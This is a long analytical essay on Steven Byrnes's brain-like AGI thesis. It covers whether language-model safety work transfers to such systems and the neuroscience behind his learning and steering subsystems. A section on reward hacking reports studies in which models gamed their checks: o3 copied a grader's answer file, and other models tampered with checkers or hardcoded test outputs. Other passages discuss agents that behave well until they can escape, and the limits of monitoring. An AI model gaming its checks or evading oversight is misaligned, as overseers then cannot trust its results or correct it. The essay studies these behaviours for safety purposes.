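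This result comes closer than any other so far to Byrnes's claim about inventing AI paradigms, since a new paradigm would also essentially be a new algorithm. But 3-SAT is an exactly stated problem, and anyone can check a proposed solution. Someone looking for a new kind of AI has to decide what to look for, and an idea that fails in a small test might have worked in a large one. So the result doesn't refute Byrnes, but it does make "always" much harder to defend, because a language model has now found, without help, an algorithm that most experts thought couldn't exist.

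Measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, count against his doubts about long, independent projects. METR estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had risen to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months, as METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. If that trend continued, it would take a little over six more doublings to reach tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours, which would happen around September 2028.

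These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, though. Wiblin noted in July that the people METR used for comparison had not seen the code before, so an experienced employee might have been much faster. He also cited METR's rule of thumb that, of tasks at the 50% level, a model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. In experiments that put AI in charge of a real café and a shop, models struggled with staff, suppliers and paperwork. Byrnes could accept that language models will complete year-long programming tasks in 2028 and still doubt that one could run a company.

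The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with him most sharply. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. By November, when the group published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the update's authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress. If they are right, language models will be better than people at inventing AI paradigms within about a year, and Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years is far too long.

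Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. That fits their forecast, but a very good programming tool would also speed up research without producing any ideas of its own. The research group Epoch AI looked more directly at the quality of the ideas in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported that none met its standard for employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

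This is the best recent evidence for Byrnes, because it concerns the kind of work he says language models will always do badly. But it is also what we would expect if language models were mastering checkable work first and vaguer work later. Epoch's tasks measured models in a single month of 2026, so they can't show that models will never improve. On balance, Byrnes has good grounds for saying that language models were still weak at open-ended research in late 2026, but little reason to be confident that they will stay that way.

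### What would prove Byrnes wrong

Aaronson is impatient with sceptics who respond to each new achievement by naming something else that AI hasn't done yet. This criticism partly applies to Byrnes, because almost no single success would disprove the claim that language models are "bad at some important things". But he has also made predictions that could fail. If a language model that had never seen linear algebra learned it from textbooks alone and then extended it, his account of continual learning would be wrong. A language model that passed his $1 billion business test would likewise refute his forecast.

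If language models invented a new AI paradigm, he would be wrong about their research ability and probably about his predicted dates, but right that AGI needed something new. He says it matters little for the technical alignment problem whether people or older AIs invent the next paradigm, although he expects it to be mainly people. On this view, rapid progress in language models could bring brain-like AGI closer, because they might discover it.

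A language model that kept updating its own weights as it worked would be harder to classify. If it went on to run companies and found new sciences, Byrnes could call it the new paradigm he expected, while his critics could call it just an improved language model. For anyone trying to make it safe, the label would matter less than how much its goals still came from imitating people and how much they came from pursuing reward.

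## Does safety work on language models carry over?

The argument from neglectedness depends heavily on how much of the safety research on language models would also help with brain-like AGI. Byrnes wrote in June 2026 that the literature on aligning language models mostly doesn't apply to the systems he has in mind, and that he skims it just enough to know what he doesn't know.

He makes his fullest argument for this in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He agrees with most alignment researchers that today's language models generally seem nice and probably aren't hiding a ruthless scheme. But he thinks they are nice for a reason that won't apply to brain-like AGI.

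### Copying people and wanting things

Byrnes asks why an AI would write a line that forms part of a skilful plan. For today's language models, he says 99% of the answer is "because a person would write it in similar circumstances". For a brain-like AGI, he says 99% of the answer is that the line serves a plan that the AI's past and present rewards made it want to carry out.

He supports the 99% with partly invented numbers. A model might produce a difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after learning to predict text, 1% after training on people's ratings and 30% after RLVR. Text prediction then accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase, or 95%. On this view, later training mostly selects among kinds of behaviour that the model has already learned from human writing. But the calculation is about competence, and motives might be easier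 to change. If a model has learned both honest and dishonest habits from text, a little more training could switch it from one to the other.

Text prediction turns observations directly into behaviour, because the model learns to write what it has seen people write. Byrnes argues that nothing like this happens in a brain. Someone watching another person learns to predict sights and sounds, but there is no simple way to translate those predictions into the commands she must send to her own muscles to act. People imitate each other, but only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does.

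In another of his examples, an observer with no social instincts sees a man queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that standing in the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, but it will join only if it already wants ice cream. Similarly, a brain-like AGI could read everything ever written about kindness and become very good at predicting how kind people behave without wanting to be kind. Its reward function would have to supply that motive.

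One reader objected that children seem to absorb much of their culture without any reward, including the idea that hidden objects still exist. Byrnes replied that baby chicks behave as if they know this even when they have never met another animal. He added that children can't be taking kindness for granted, because people in every culture know they could be mean instead. The reader mostly conceded, but still suspected that early imitation helps shape people's social drives.

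### Training on human ratings

Companies make language models more helpful partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's replies, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the predicted rating serves as the reward. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that training maximises

predicted rating − β × drift

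where drift measures how much the model's word probabilities have changed and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the model may find strange text that the second network wrongly rates highly.

In an imagined conversation, Byrnes has a language-model researcher say that this failure is harmless, because the model just starts printing "bean bean bean". Byrnes answers that a language model is already competent before RLHF, so a gentle adjustment can make it more cooperative and leave most of its competence intact. A brain-like AGI would have to get all its competent behaviour from RL. If developers limited RL too much, the agent would never learn to do much, but with enough RL to become capable, it would plan ways to exploit whatever the rating network gets wrong. He thinks the same problem would arise if a language model gave the ratings by applying written principles.

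Another reader was more hopeful about learned ratings, arguing that judging something is often easier than doing it, that the judge can be as capable as the system it judges, and that spam filters work well in practice. Byrnes replied that people improved spam filters by waiting for them to fail and then fixing them, which won't work with an agent that behaves well until it can escape. He added that a judge able to follow that agent's long-range planning would itself have to be an aligned AGI. His reply is strong for the most dangerous failures but weaker for early systems that can't yet do much harm, where ratings might still help developers understand something about how the agent learns.

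### Reading an AI's thoughts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or program can check it for signs of cheating. This is possible because the models learned to reason in human language, and because writing lets them take more consecutive steps of thought. A brain-like agent would plan by running its world model, as MuZero does, and wouldn't need to put anything into words. Developers could reward it for describing its plans, but it would then choose its descriptions to get reward, as it does its other actions.

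Interpretability researchers avoid this problem by trying to understand a network's internal activity directly. Byrnes has met a number of people who expect this to make brain-like AGI safe. He argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that some of what the agent learns may be too hard to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charismatic. Even if researchers could explain any single entry in its world model, they would have millions to explain. The agent would also keep learning, so developers would have to keep pausing it to analyse it again, and a company that did this might lose to a more careless competitor.

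Most of these difficulties also affect language models. Only the need to keep repeating the analysis is specific to continual learning, and how serious that is depends on how quickly the important parts change. If the agent's internal representation of deceiving its supervisor stayed much the same for months, a monitor could watch for it without understanding everything else, but nobody can check whether it would because no such agent exists. Byrnes supports interpretability as part of a plan and objects only to relying on it alone.

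Some facts about an agent's internals may hold however developers build it. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, describes a theorem that Richens and colleagues published in 2025. It covers agents that can observe everything relevant about their environment and don't choose actions at random. If such an agent performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently varied set of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good estimate of

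P(s′ | s, a)

the probability that action a in situation s will lead to situation s′. In other words, it must have a world model, whether or not its designers put one there. Results like this could carry over from language models to brain-like AGI. But the theorem concerns what an agent knows, and Byrnes is mainly worried about what it wants.

### Supervising a system that keeps learning

Companies test a language model before release and expect the released version to be the same model. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, warned that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, static base model. A brain-like AGI that passed its tests in January could keep learning and have new knowledge, plans and desires by June.

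Byrnes sees a similar problem with amplified oversight, in which weaker but trustworthy AIs supervise stronger ones. He imagines a strong AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a startup. A weaker AI that spot-checked 0.1% of its decisions wouldn't know enough to judge them, and catching up might take almost as much work as redoing the project. The supervisor's own motives might also change as it learned. He may be overstating the difficulty, since human auditors catch embezzlers without learning to run the business, though they usually have records that the embezzler couldn't completely control.

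Continual learning makes another problem less serious. Researchers who study language models worry that a model will learn the wrong goal in training and pursue it in new situations after release. A brain-like agent's reward function would still be running, so it could correct a new behaviour soon after the agent tried it. Byrnes therefore thinks the worry matters only when the agent does something nobody can undo, such as permanently editing its own reward function, or when it deliberately avoids an experience, as people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to start craving it.

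### When language models game their rewards

Byrnes thinks the difference between language models and brain-like AGI could shrink as developers use more RLVR. He thinks most of the nice behaviour a model learns from text is genuine, but a little of it would turn into betrayal given the opportunity. RLHF removes much rude and incoherent behaviour but affects both kinds of nice behaviour equally, so their ratio stays the same. He expects RLVR to increase the treacherous share because it rewards success by any available means. He doesn't know whether better training could prevent this entirely. If it can't, research on reward functions could become useful for language models too.

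*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It gave 13 models tasks, such as processing data and searching logs, that all offered opportunities to cheat. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks. The instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It found a file of answers meant for the grading program and copied the answers.

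The most useful comparison is between two models that DeepSeek built from the same text-trained network. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from examples, cheated 0.6% of the time, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to RL, cheated 13.9% of the time. Their later training differed in other ways too, so RL may not explain the whole gap. RL also doesn't make cheating inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated 0% of the time. But Thaman found that models that had almost never cheated did so more often on harder versions of the tasks.

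*Countdown-Code* (2026) followed three Qwen models through training, which gives better evidence about cause and effect. The models first learned from example solutions, then went through RL in an environment where they could override the program that checked their answers. All three cheated more after this training. The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, where 5–40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. There the models wrote the expected answers into their code instead of tampering with the checker, so they seem to have learned a general tendency to cheat as well as a particular trick.

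*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that character training didn't prevent gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, from cheating in later RL. The researchers first trained versions of the model to follow assigned rules or hold certain values, then put them through RL on programming tasks with loopholes. The result fits Byrnes's view that RLVR can undo good behaviour learned earlier, although the researchers deliberately chose tasks that rewarded cheating.

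A more capable model can also find flaws in a reward function that a weaker one misses. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had models search, on 49 programming tasks, for code that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found such code for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found it for 57.8%. Because the models were asked to find exploits, the results measure their ability to do so and are little evidence of whether they are inclined to. Still, this is a clear example of the specification gaming that Byrnes wrote about in 2022. He says worrying about it became unfashionable once chatbots began following instructions sensibly.

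These studies support the idea that work on reward functions will matter for language models, but they don't show that the models want reward for its own sake. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every frontier model it tested tried to cheat on hard problems, and it describes the behaviour as a learned shortcut. The fixes may also carry over less well than the findings about the problem. Thaman cut cheating by 87.7% by closing off simple shortcuts, with no loss of performance on the tasks. That is a good result for today's models, but if an agent does something irreversible when it first finds a loophole, developers can't close the loophole in time.

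### Preparing for an extended language model

Byrnes's coworker Seth Herd, who wrote *My research agenda and work*, takes a middle position. Herd spent about 23 years building neural network models of brain function and now tries to predict how developers will extend language models and what will go wrong. He gives a 50% to 90% chance that the first AI able to take control will be a language model with added human-like abilities. He expects developers to add lasting memory, executive function, and better awareness of its own uncertainty and mistakes.

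Herd expects companies to align this system mostly with today's methods, but he thinks those methods will produce different results once a model can remember and reconsider. After a year of work, for example, a model that learned to be helpful in short conversations might change its mind about what being helpful means. Studying the frozen model would be a good start, but researchers would also need to study how the whole system changed over time. The open questions in *angles of attack for continual learning safety* include how easy language models will be to monitor as their abilities develop and how likely they are to become misaligned by reflecting on their goals.

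Herd proposes having a separate copy of the model review each plan before the agent acts on it or stores it in memory. This relies on a language model's existing grasp of ordinary instructions, which a brain-like AGI wouldn't have at the start. He concedes that a highly intelligent model could probably get around the review, and sees it as one safeguard among several.

His approach can draw on far more existing research than Byrnes's can, but he has to guess the design correctly. In 2023 he focused on programs such as AutoGPT, which add software for memory and planning to a language model. They didn't quickly become useful, and he says he was largely wrong about the speed and order of events. If a small team builds brain-like AGI without a language model, much of his work won't apply.

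### The case for a gradual transition

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*. He agreed that MuZero and language models can be very different for alignment, but thought that RLHF, interpretability and control could all carry over straightforwardly. Control means limiting the damage an AI can do even if it has bad motives, for example by monitoring it and restricting its access. Greenblatt expects that if a MuZero-like approach succeeds, developers will probably develop it gradually and use language models as components. He also expects them to build a weaker version before they reach AGI, which would give safety researchers something to test.

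His view is most convincing for control, because restricting what an AI can do works in much the same way whatever kind of AI it is. It is less convincing for RLHF, since his short comment doesn't address Byrnes's argument that RL would have to push much harder. A language model inside the agent could restore some of the benefits of imitation, but rewards might still erode them. Another reader suggested adding the dangerous ingredients to language models one at a time and working out alignment methods at each stage. The reader admitted that adding the last ingredient would still be frightening, because the earlier methods could fail just when failure became catastrophic.

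Some people who work on language models worry that today's good behaviour may not last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for an internal Anthropic audience, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher argues that models are becoming so good at recognising tests that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would act without human constraints. If so, today's findings may be a poor guide even to the next language models. Those findings could still be the best evidence available about brain-like AGI, since the alternative is to reason from brains and much simpler RL agents.

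Greenblatt's case would be much stronger if researchers had several years to study a weak brain-like AI, but Byrnes expects them to have much less time. He also doubts that a scheming AI slightly less capable than people would give him what he needs, because he doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy.

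## The brain as a learning system and a steering system

Byrnes's expectations about brain-like AGI depend on a theory about what different parts of the human brain do. On this theory, more than 90% of the brain by volume, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, starts out with no useful knowledge or skills and has to learn them. The rest, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, and the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord. The Steering Subsystem contains reflexes and drives that genes specify in detail, and it sends rewards and other signals that shape what the Learning Subsystem learns. If Byrnes is right, engineers could copy most of what makes people intelligent without copying what makes them care about each other.

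### What it means to learn from scratch

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of his introductory series, Byrnes puts three large structures in the Learning Subsystem: the cortex (in which he includes the hippocampus and part of the amygdala), the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum at the back of the head. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%. In July 2024 he lowered the total from 96% after deciding that he had been wrong to include all of the thalamus, which passes signals to the cortex, and the pallidum, which lies next to the striatum.

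Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning. A neural network with random starting weights fits this definition. So does a blank flash drive, which can't return any information until someone stores some on it. Byrnes thinks of the cortex as a very elaborate memory that can find patterns in what it stores and use them to make predictions.

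The definition allows a lot of innate structure. Genes can specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between regions, how quickly each region learns and at what age it learns best. These factors can make some things much easier to learn than others. Byrnes says even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would count as learning from scratch, although he doesn't think the cortex is like that.

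Learning from scratch can also produce behaviour that most people would call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but contains no instructions for singing one. The bird's learning algorithm could find the right sounds by trial and error. Every bird of the species might learn much the same song this way without hearing a teacher.

Not every lasting change in the brain counts as the work of a learning algorithm. Some connections in the mouse hypothalamus strengthen when the mouse wins fights, and this makes it more aggressive. Byrnes compares this to a program that keeps a tally. The tally changes with experience, but it can only track fights. A learning algorithm might adjust millions of connections and discover patterns that evolution didn't build in.

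### Why the brain sees everything twice

In *Two subsystems*, the next post in the series, Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to the part of a company's software that determines which tax forms to attach in California. The subsystem is full of rules for specific situations, such as getting goosebumps in the cold. A mouse has a rule for escaping birds of prey, which makes it run if a dark shape expands overhead. A brainstem circuit detects the shape and connects directly to a circuit for running away.

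The mouse also has a visual cortex, which can learn to recognise far more than dark shapes. But if the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genes don't determine which of its neurons will come to represent a diving bird, so they can't connect those neurons to the escape circuit. The brainstem therefore needs its own visual system, with the same wiring in every mouse. Byrnes thinks this duplication makes good sense, though the neuroscientist David Linden has used it as an example of evolution's clumsy design. Byrnes would give an AGI two sensory systems too.

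Byrnes thinks the learning and steering subsystems are both ancient and have both grown much more complex. His theory can sound like the old idea of a "lizard brain" with a newer, rational brain on top, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. That idea was wrong about evolution, because the earliest vertebrates already had a primitive version of the cortex half a billion years ago. Byrnes does link intelligence to the size of the telencephalon, which consists mostly of the cortex and striatum. It makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a human's, and reaches 77% in some parrots. These figures suggest that flexible behaviour needs a large telencephalon, but they don't show that the telencephalon learns from scratch.

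### One algorithm for many jobs

The adult cortex handles vision, hearing, language, movement and planning, yet its structure is similar throughout, with six layers of similar kinds of cells in most areas. Byrnes and many others infer that all of it runs roughly the same learning algorithm on different inputs, much as one neural network design can learn to produce text, images or music. If so, Byrnes can't see how each region could already have its own skills at birth.

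The uniformity is approximate. Researchers have distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex, which differ in the thickness of their layers and in their connections. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm. He points out that the older, three-layered parts of the cortex shade gradually into the six-layered parts, which would be odd if they ran unrelated programs. Still, similar anatomy doesn't prove that the connections start out random, just as two identical computers can come from the factory with different software.

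Experiments on ferrets tested more directly how much a brain region's function depends on its input. Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. In 2000 the team reported that neurons in the auditory cortex responded to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and formed a similar map of those angles, though a less orderly one.

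In a companion experiment, the researchers rewired only one half of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one side for a reward after a light and to the other after a sound, using lights that the normal half could process. When the researchers later used lights that only the rewired half could process, the ferrets usually went to the side they had learned for light. The auditory cortex had evidently learned to support a kind of vision. But its imperfect map suggests that it kept some of its original organisation, and the results don't rule out an innate tendency throughout the cortex to develop edge detectors.

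Another of Byrnes's arguments concerns tiny neurons called granule cells. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of the brain's neurons, and each one combines a few of the signals that reach it. He thinks chance determines which of the nearby signals each cell receives. A genome that holds less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If the signals are mixed at random, the neurons that receive the mixture must learn to interpret it before they can use it. This is a good argument about the cerebellum but a weaker one about the cortex, where the wiring is much less clearly random.

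If the cortex is useless at first, other parts of the brain must produce all of a newborn's useful behaviour. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. This fits the theory well, although a cortex that doesn't yet control movement might still perceive things.

Results from older babies are harder to interpret because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. Some learning probably happens in the womb too. Even simple observations can mislead. Two respected books report that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

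### Counting kinds of cells

Genes can build a specific circuit only if there is some way to distinguish one neuron from another, so a region full of innate circuits should contain many cell types. A general-purpose learning system could reuse a smaller number of types. Two studies published in December 2023 made it possible to compare regions by cell type across the whole mouse brain.

*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorts about 4 million cells into 5,322 clusters according to which genes were active in them. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters. The midbrain and most of the hindbrain belong to the brainstem. The cortex, defined broadly to include the hippocampus, had only a middling number of clusters, even though it is 4 to 15 times larger than the other major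 structures and the researchers sampled far more cells from it.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with different methods in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*. They took nearly 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice and sorted them into 4,998 clusters. The midbrain was the most diverse region, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem. There are signs of the same pattern in people. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* reports that, in an atlas of the adult human brain, an unusually varied group of neurons was most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain and least common in the telencephalon.

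*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk magazine article by a researcher who finds Byrnes's theory persuasive, presents the mouse results as support for it. The theory would predict these results, but some details fit it less well. Yao and colleagues found that the many clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem resemble each other closely, while those in the cortex differ more. A single area of the cortex also contains more clusters than many of the small clumps of neurons that make up the hypothalamus. Yao's team suggests that the lower parts of the brain mainly serve survival and have changed little during evolution, which is compatible with Byrnes's view. But a count of cell types in adult mice can't show whether the cortex had useful knowledge at birth.

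### Switching drives on and off in mice

Experiments on particular groups of cells give much better evidence about what the hypothalamus does. In 2011 Dayu Lin and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a small part of the hypothalamus of male mice. The mice attacked females and an inflated glove, neither of which male mice normally attack.

Other cells in the hypothalamus promote care for the young. A 2024 review, *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, describes neurons that produce a substance called galanin. Destroying these neurons made both mothers and fathers much worse at looking after pups, and activating them in males that had never mated stopped those males from attacking pups.

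*Cell Type-Specific Hormonal Signaling Configures Hypothalamic Circuits for Parenting* (2025) examined an earlier part of the circuit. The researchers used a drug to activate another group of hypothalamic neurons, which made virgin females behave more like parents. Activating these neurons also switched on many of the galanin neurons, even with no pups present. In mothers, 48.1% of the galanin neurons examined were active after the drug, compared with 7.7% after an injection of salt water.

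Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for the source of the need for company. They isolated adult female mice, siblings that shared a cage, for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer the mice had been apart, the more time they spent together afterwards. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days, much as a meal satisfies hunger.

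The researchers then recorded from neurons in the hypothalamus. One group was active while a mouse was alone and fell silent when a companion arrived, and a separate group became active at the reunion. When the researchers used light to activate the first group in mice that had plenty of company, the mice sought more. The mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, so the activity was probably unpleasant. Silencing the same neurons made isolated mice less eager for company. The mice relied on touch to tell whether they had company, and the hypothalamus could use touch without any learned idea of what a companion is.

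These neurons work as part of wider circuits. *Parenting*, a 2020 review, notes that parenting depends on circuits throughout the brain, and that every area known to be involved is also essential for other behaviour. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (Zhao, Chae and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects of isolation varied with the animal's sex and the situation. The experiments are strong evidence that the hypothalamus contains specific social drives. They provide less evidence about whether the cortex also has innate drives, and human compassion may be much more complicated than a mouse's wish for company.

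### The case for innate knowledge

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals know too much too soon for learning to explain most of their behaviour. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth. Zador thinks evolution supplies much of the necessary wiring, and that this wiring also lets animals learn quickly from little experience. On this view, evolution is the closest thing in nature to the long training of a neural network, and an animal's own learning is more like a final adjustment.

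Zador also saw that the genome is far too small to list every connection. The human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need

10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits, which is about 600,000 times too small to specify every connection in the brain individually. Zador concluded that genes must contain compact rules for wiring the brain. Byrnes uses the same shortage to argue that much of the fine wiring is random. Both could be right about different parts of the brain, because a short rule can produce a lot of regular wiring but can't specify billions of unrelated details.

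Byrnes agrees that foals walk within an hour of birth without learning to. He thinks the brainstem contains the necessary circuits, and he objects that Zador treats the brain as a whole without considering that the cortex might be very different from the brainstem. This is a fair reply about walking, but innate abilities elsewhere in the brain don't show that the cortex has none. The dispute is therefore about what the cortex can do before any experience.

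A commenter on Byrnes's post raised evidence that seems to conflict with his theory. In animals whose eyelids researchers had kept closed, neurons in the visual cortex still responded to edges at particular angles. Byrnes notes in the post that waves of activity sweep across the retina before birth, and suggests they might serve as practice data for the cortex. This could reconcile the finding with his theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If genes provide both the learning algorithm and the practice data, and every animal ends up with the same edge detectors, it makes little practical difference whether we call the detectors learned or innate.

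Faces present a similar problem. In 2022 Heather Kosakowski and colleagues reported that babies between two and nine months old already had an area of cortex that responded more to faces than to other things. But when Michael Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys that never saw a face, the monkeys didn't develop the usual face areas, although they did develop areas that responded to hands. Genes may largely determine where in the cortex face areas form, while what those areas learn comes from experience. Byrnes's definition allows for that, and he thinks the brainstem helps by making newborns look at faces.

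The strict version of Byrnes's theory, in which the cortex does nothing useful until it learns, therefore remains unproven. His argument about AI depends on a much weaker claim. He asked the commenter whether a program that learned from scratch could end up doing the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons. The commenter agreed that it could, perhaps after longer training, and doubted that what evolution had built into the cortex was strictly necessary.

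### Why the learner may be easier to copy

Byrnes argues that most of the complexity of an adult brain comes from about a billion seconds of learning. To build something like it, engineers would need to understand only how the brain learns, just as they can train an image classifier without knowing how the trained classifier works. This is his reply to the common objection that the brain is too complicated for anyone to build something like it for centuries.

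Byrnes also expects the learning algorithm to be fairly simple because it has to work on so many subjects. Human brains invented quantum mechanics, which had nothing to do with anything our ancestors faced. He finds it much easier to imagine an algorithm doing this by relying on very general facts, such as that patterns tend to recur and things are often made of other things, than by using a huge collection of special-purpose tricks.

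Some of the brain's structure may also be optional. People born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold jobs, and infants sometimes recover fully from serious brain damage. Where the wiring details matter, engineers could copy them from published neuroscience.

All this makes the learner simpler than an adult brain, but even a simple learner may be very hard to discover. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century without finding its algorithm.

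### Human motives don't come free

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possible contents of an AGI's Steering Subsystem by whether intelligence requires them and whether people have them. Curiosity is probably necessary, at least at first. Early reinforcement learning programs made almost no progress in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare, and researchers got better results partly by rewarding programs for exploring. An AGI might also need something to direct its attention to people and language, since it could otherwise spend all its time studying the shapes of clouds. Once it knew enough, it could do without innate curiosity, because it would have learned that new information helps it get what it wants.

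Byrnes thinks general intelligence does not require compassion, guilt or a sense of fairness. His main evidence is that some sociopaths understand science, language and other people very well and can carry out elaborate plans. He says they can answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about the answers. He also says that people with autism or schizophrenia, and a woman known as SM who has no amygdala, differ from most people in their social drives but still have general intelligence.

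Intelligent sociopaths show that intelligence doesn't require the usual set of social drives. They are weaker evidence that a mind could do without any social drives, because even sociopaths have some, as Byrnes says, and they grow up among people who teach and look after them. An AGI that never wanted to please or impress anyone might learn much less from people than a child does. But engineers could replace that wish with something simpler, such as a reward for paying attention to speech.

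Jeff Hawkins, an inventor and brain theorist, also divides the brain into a learner and a source of drives, but he argues that a cortex has no goals of its own and is no more dangerous than a map. Byrnes agrees about the cortex but replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. A system that runs a company or does research needs something to motivate it, so its designers will have to add a Steering Subsystem, and the danger depends on what they put in it.

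Byrnes expects AI developers to think about compassion only after the system works. By then they may have little time to find out how compassion works in humans, and the variety of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem suggests that the mechanism could be very intricate.

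## How innate drives turn into wants and plans

Byrnes has to explain how an innate liking for sweet food can lead an adult to phone a bakery and order a cake for next week. He proposes a loop between the learning and steering parts of the brain. He has revised this explanation several times, most recently in 2026, and presents it as his current belief, without claiming that neuroscientists agree on it.

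### From a thought to an action

The loop begins when the cortex produces a thought, which is Byrnes's word for whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, such as recalling a memory, making a plan or deciding to stand up. Perception and existing beliefs limit which thoughts are possible. A woman looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it, but she can't think that she is seeing one. She can still think of many other things, such as going to a bakery for cake.

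A large set of learned predictors, called the Thought Assessors, then responds to the thought. Each one forecasts something relevant to the Steering Subsystem, such as whether she will soon taste something sweet, feel pain or release the stress hormone cortisol. One forecasts how good or bad things will be overall. Byrnes guesses there are hundreds of these predictors and places most of them in the striatum and parts of the amygdala.

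Genes can't wire innate circuits to an idea that the cortex has yet to learn, such as cake, which is also why a mouse has two visual systems. The predictors get around this problem because genes can specify which neurons carry the forecast of a sweet taste. The predictors turn any thought into the same fixed list of forecasts, which Byrnes calls a scorecard.

The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with signals from the body, such as hunger and pain, and outputs the valence of the thought. If the woman feels sick, the forecast of eating lowers the valence of ordering a cake, even though she knows she'll be well by next week. She may order it anyway because the overall forecast outweighs her nausea. Or she may think of herself as a sensible person who plans ahead, a new thought with its own valence.

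A thought with positive valence stays, brings up related thoughts and can set muscles moving. If the valence is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another. Byrnes thinks the cortex can consider only one whole plan at a time, because a plan to go to the gym and a plan to go to a café would need different patterns of activity in the same neurons. He cites recordings that Johnson and Redish published in 2007, in which the brains of rats at a fork in a maze seemed to represent first one path and then the other.

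### How later events correct the forecasts

In *The short-term predictor*, the fourth post of his series, Byrnes describes the simplest version of a Thought Assessor. If a golfer often hears "Fore!" half a second before a ball hits her in the face, she will learn to flinch at the shout. A predictor in her brain receives context signals from the rest of the brain, and afterwards a supervisory signal that indicates what its output should have been. It strengthens its connections to any context signals that tend to come shortly before the ball hits her. This is faster than trial and error because the predictor gets the right answer each time, rather than only finding out whether its output was right or wrong.

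Planning further ahead requires one more piece of circuitry. Byrnes imagines being cold downstairs and deciding to go up for a sweater. His body gets no benefit during the thirty-second climb, so the Steering Subsystem has no evidence for or against the plan. It adopts the predictor's forecast that the plan is good, and he keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits detect the warmth and override the forecast with their own signal, which trains the predictor.

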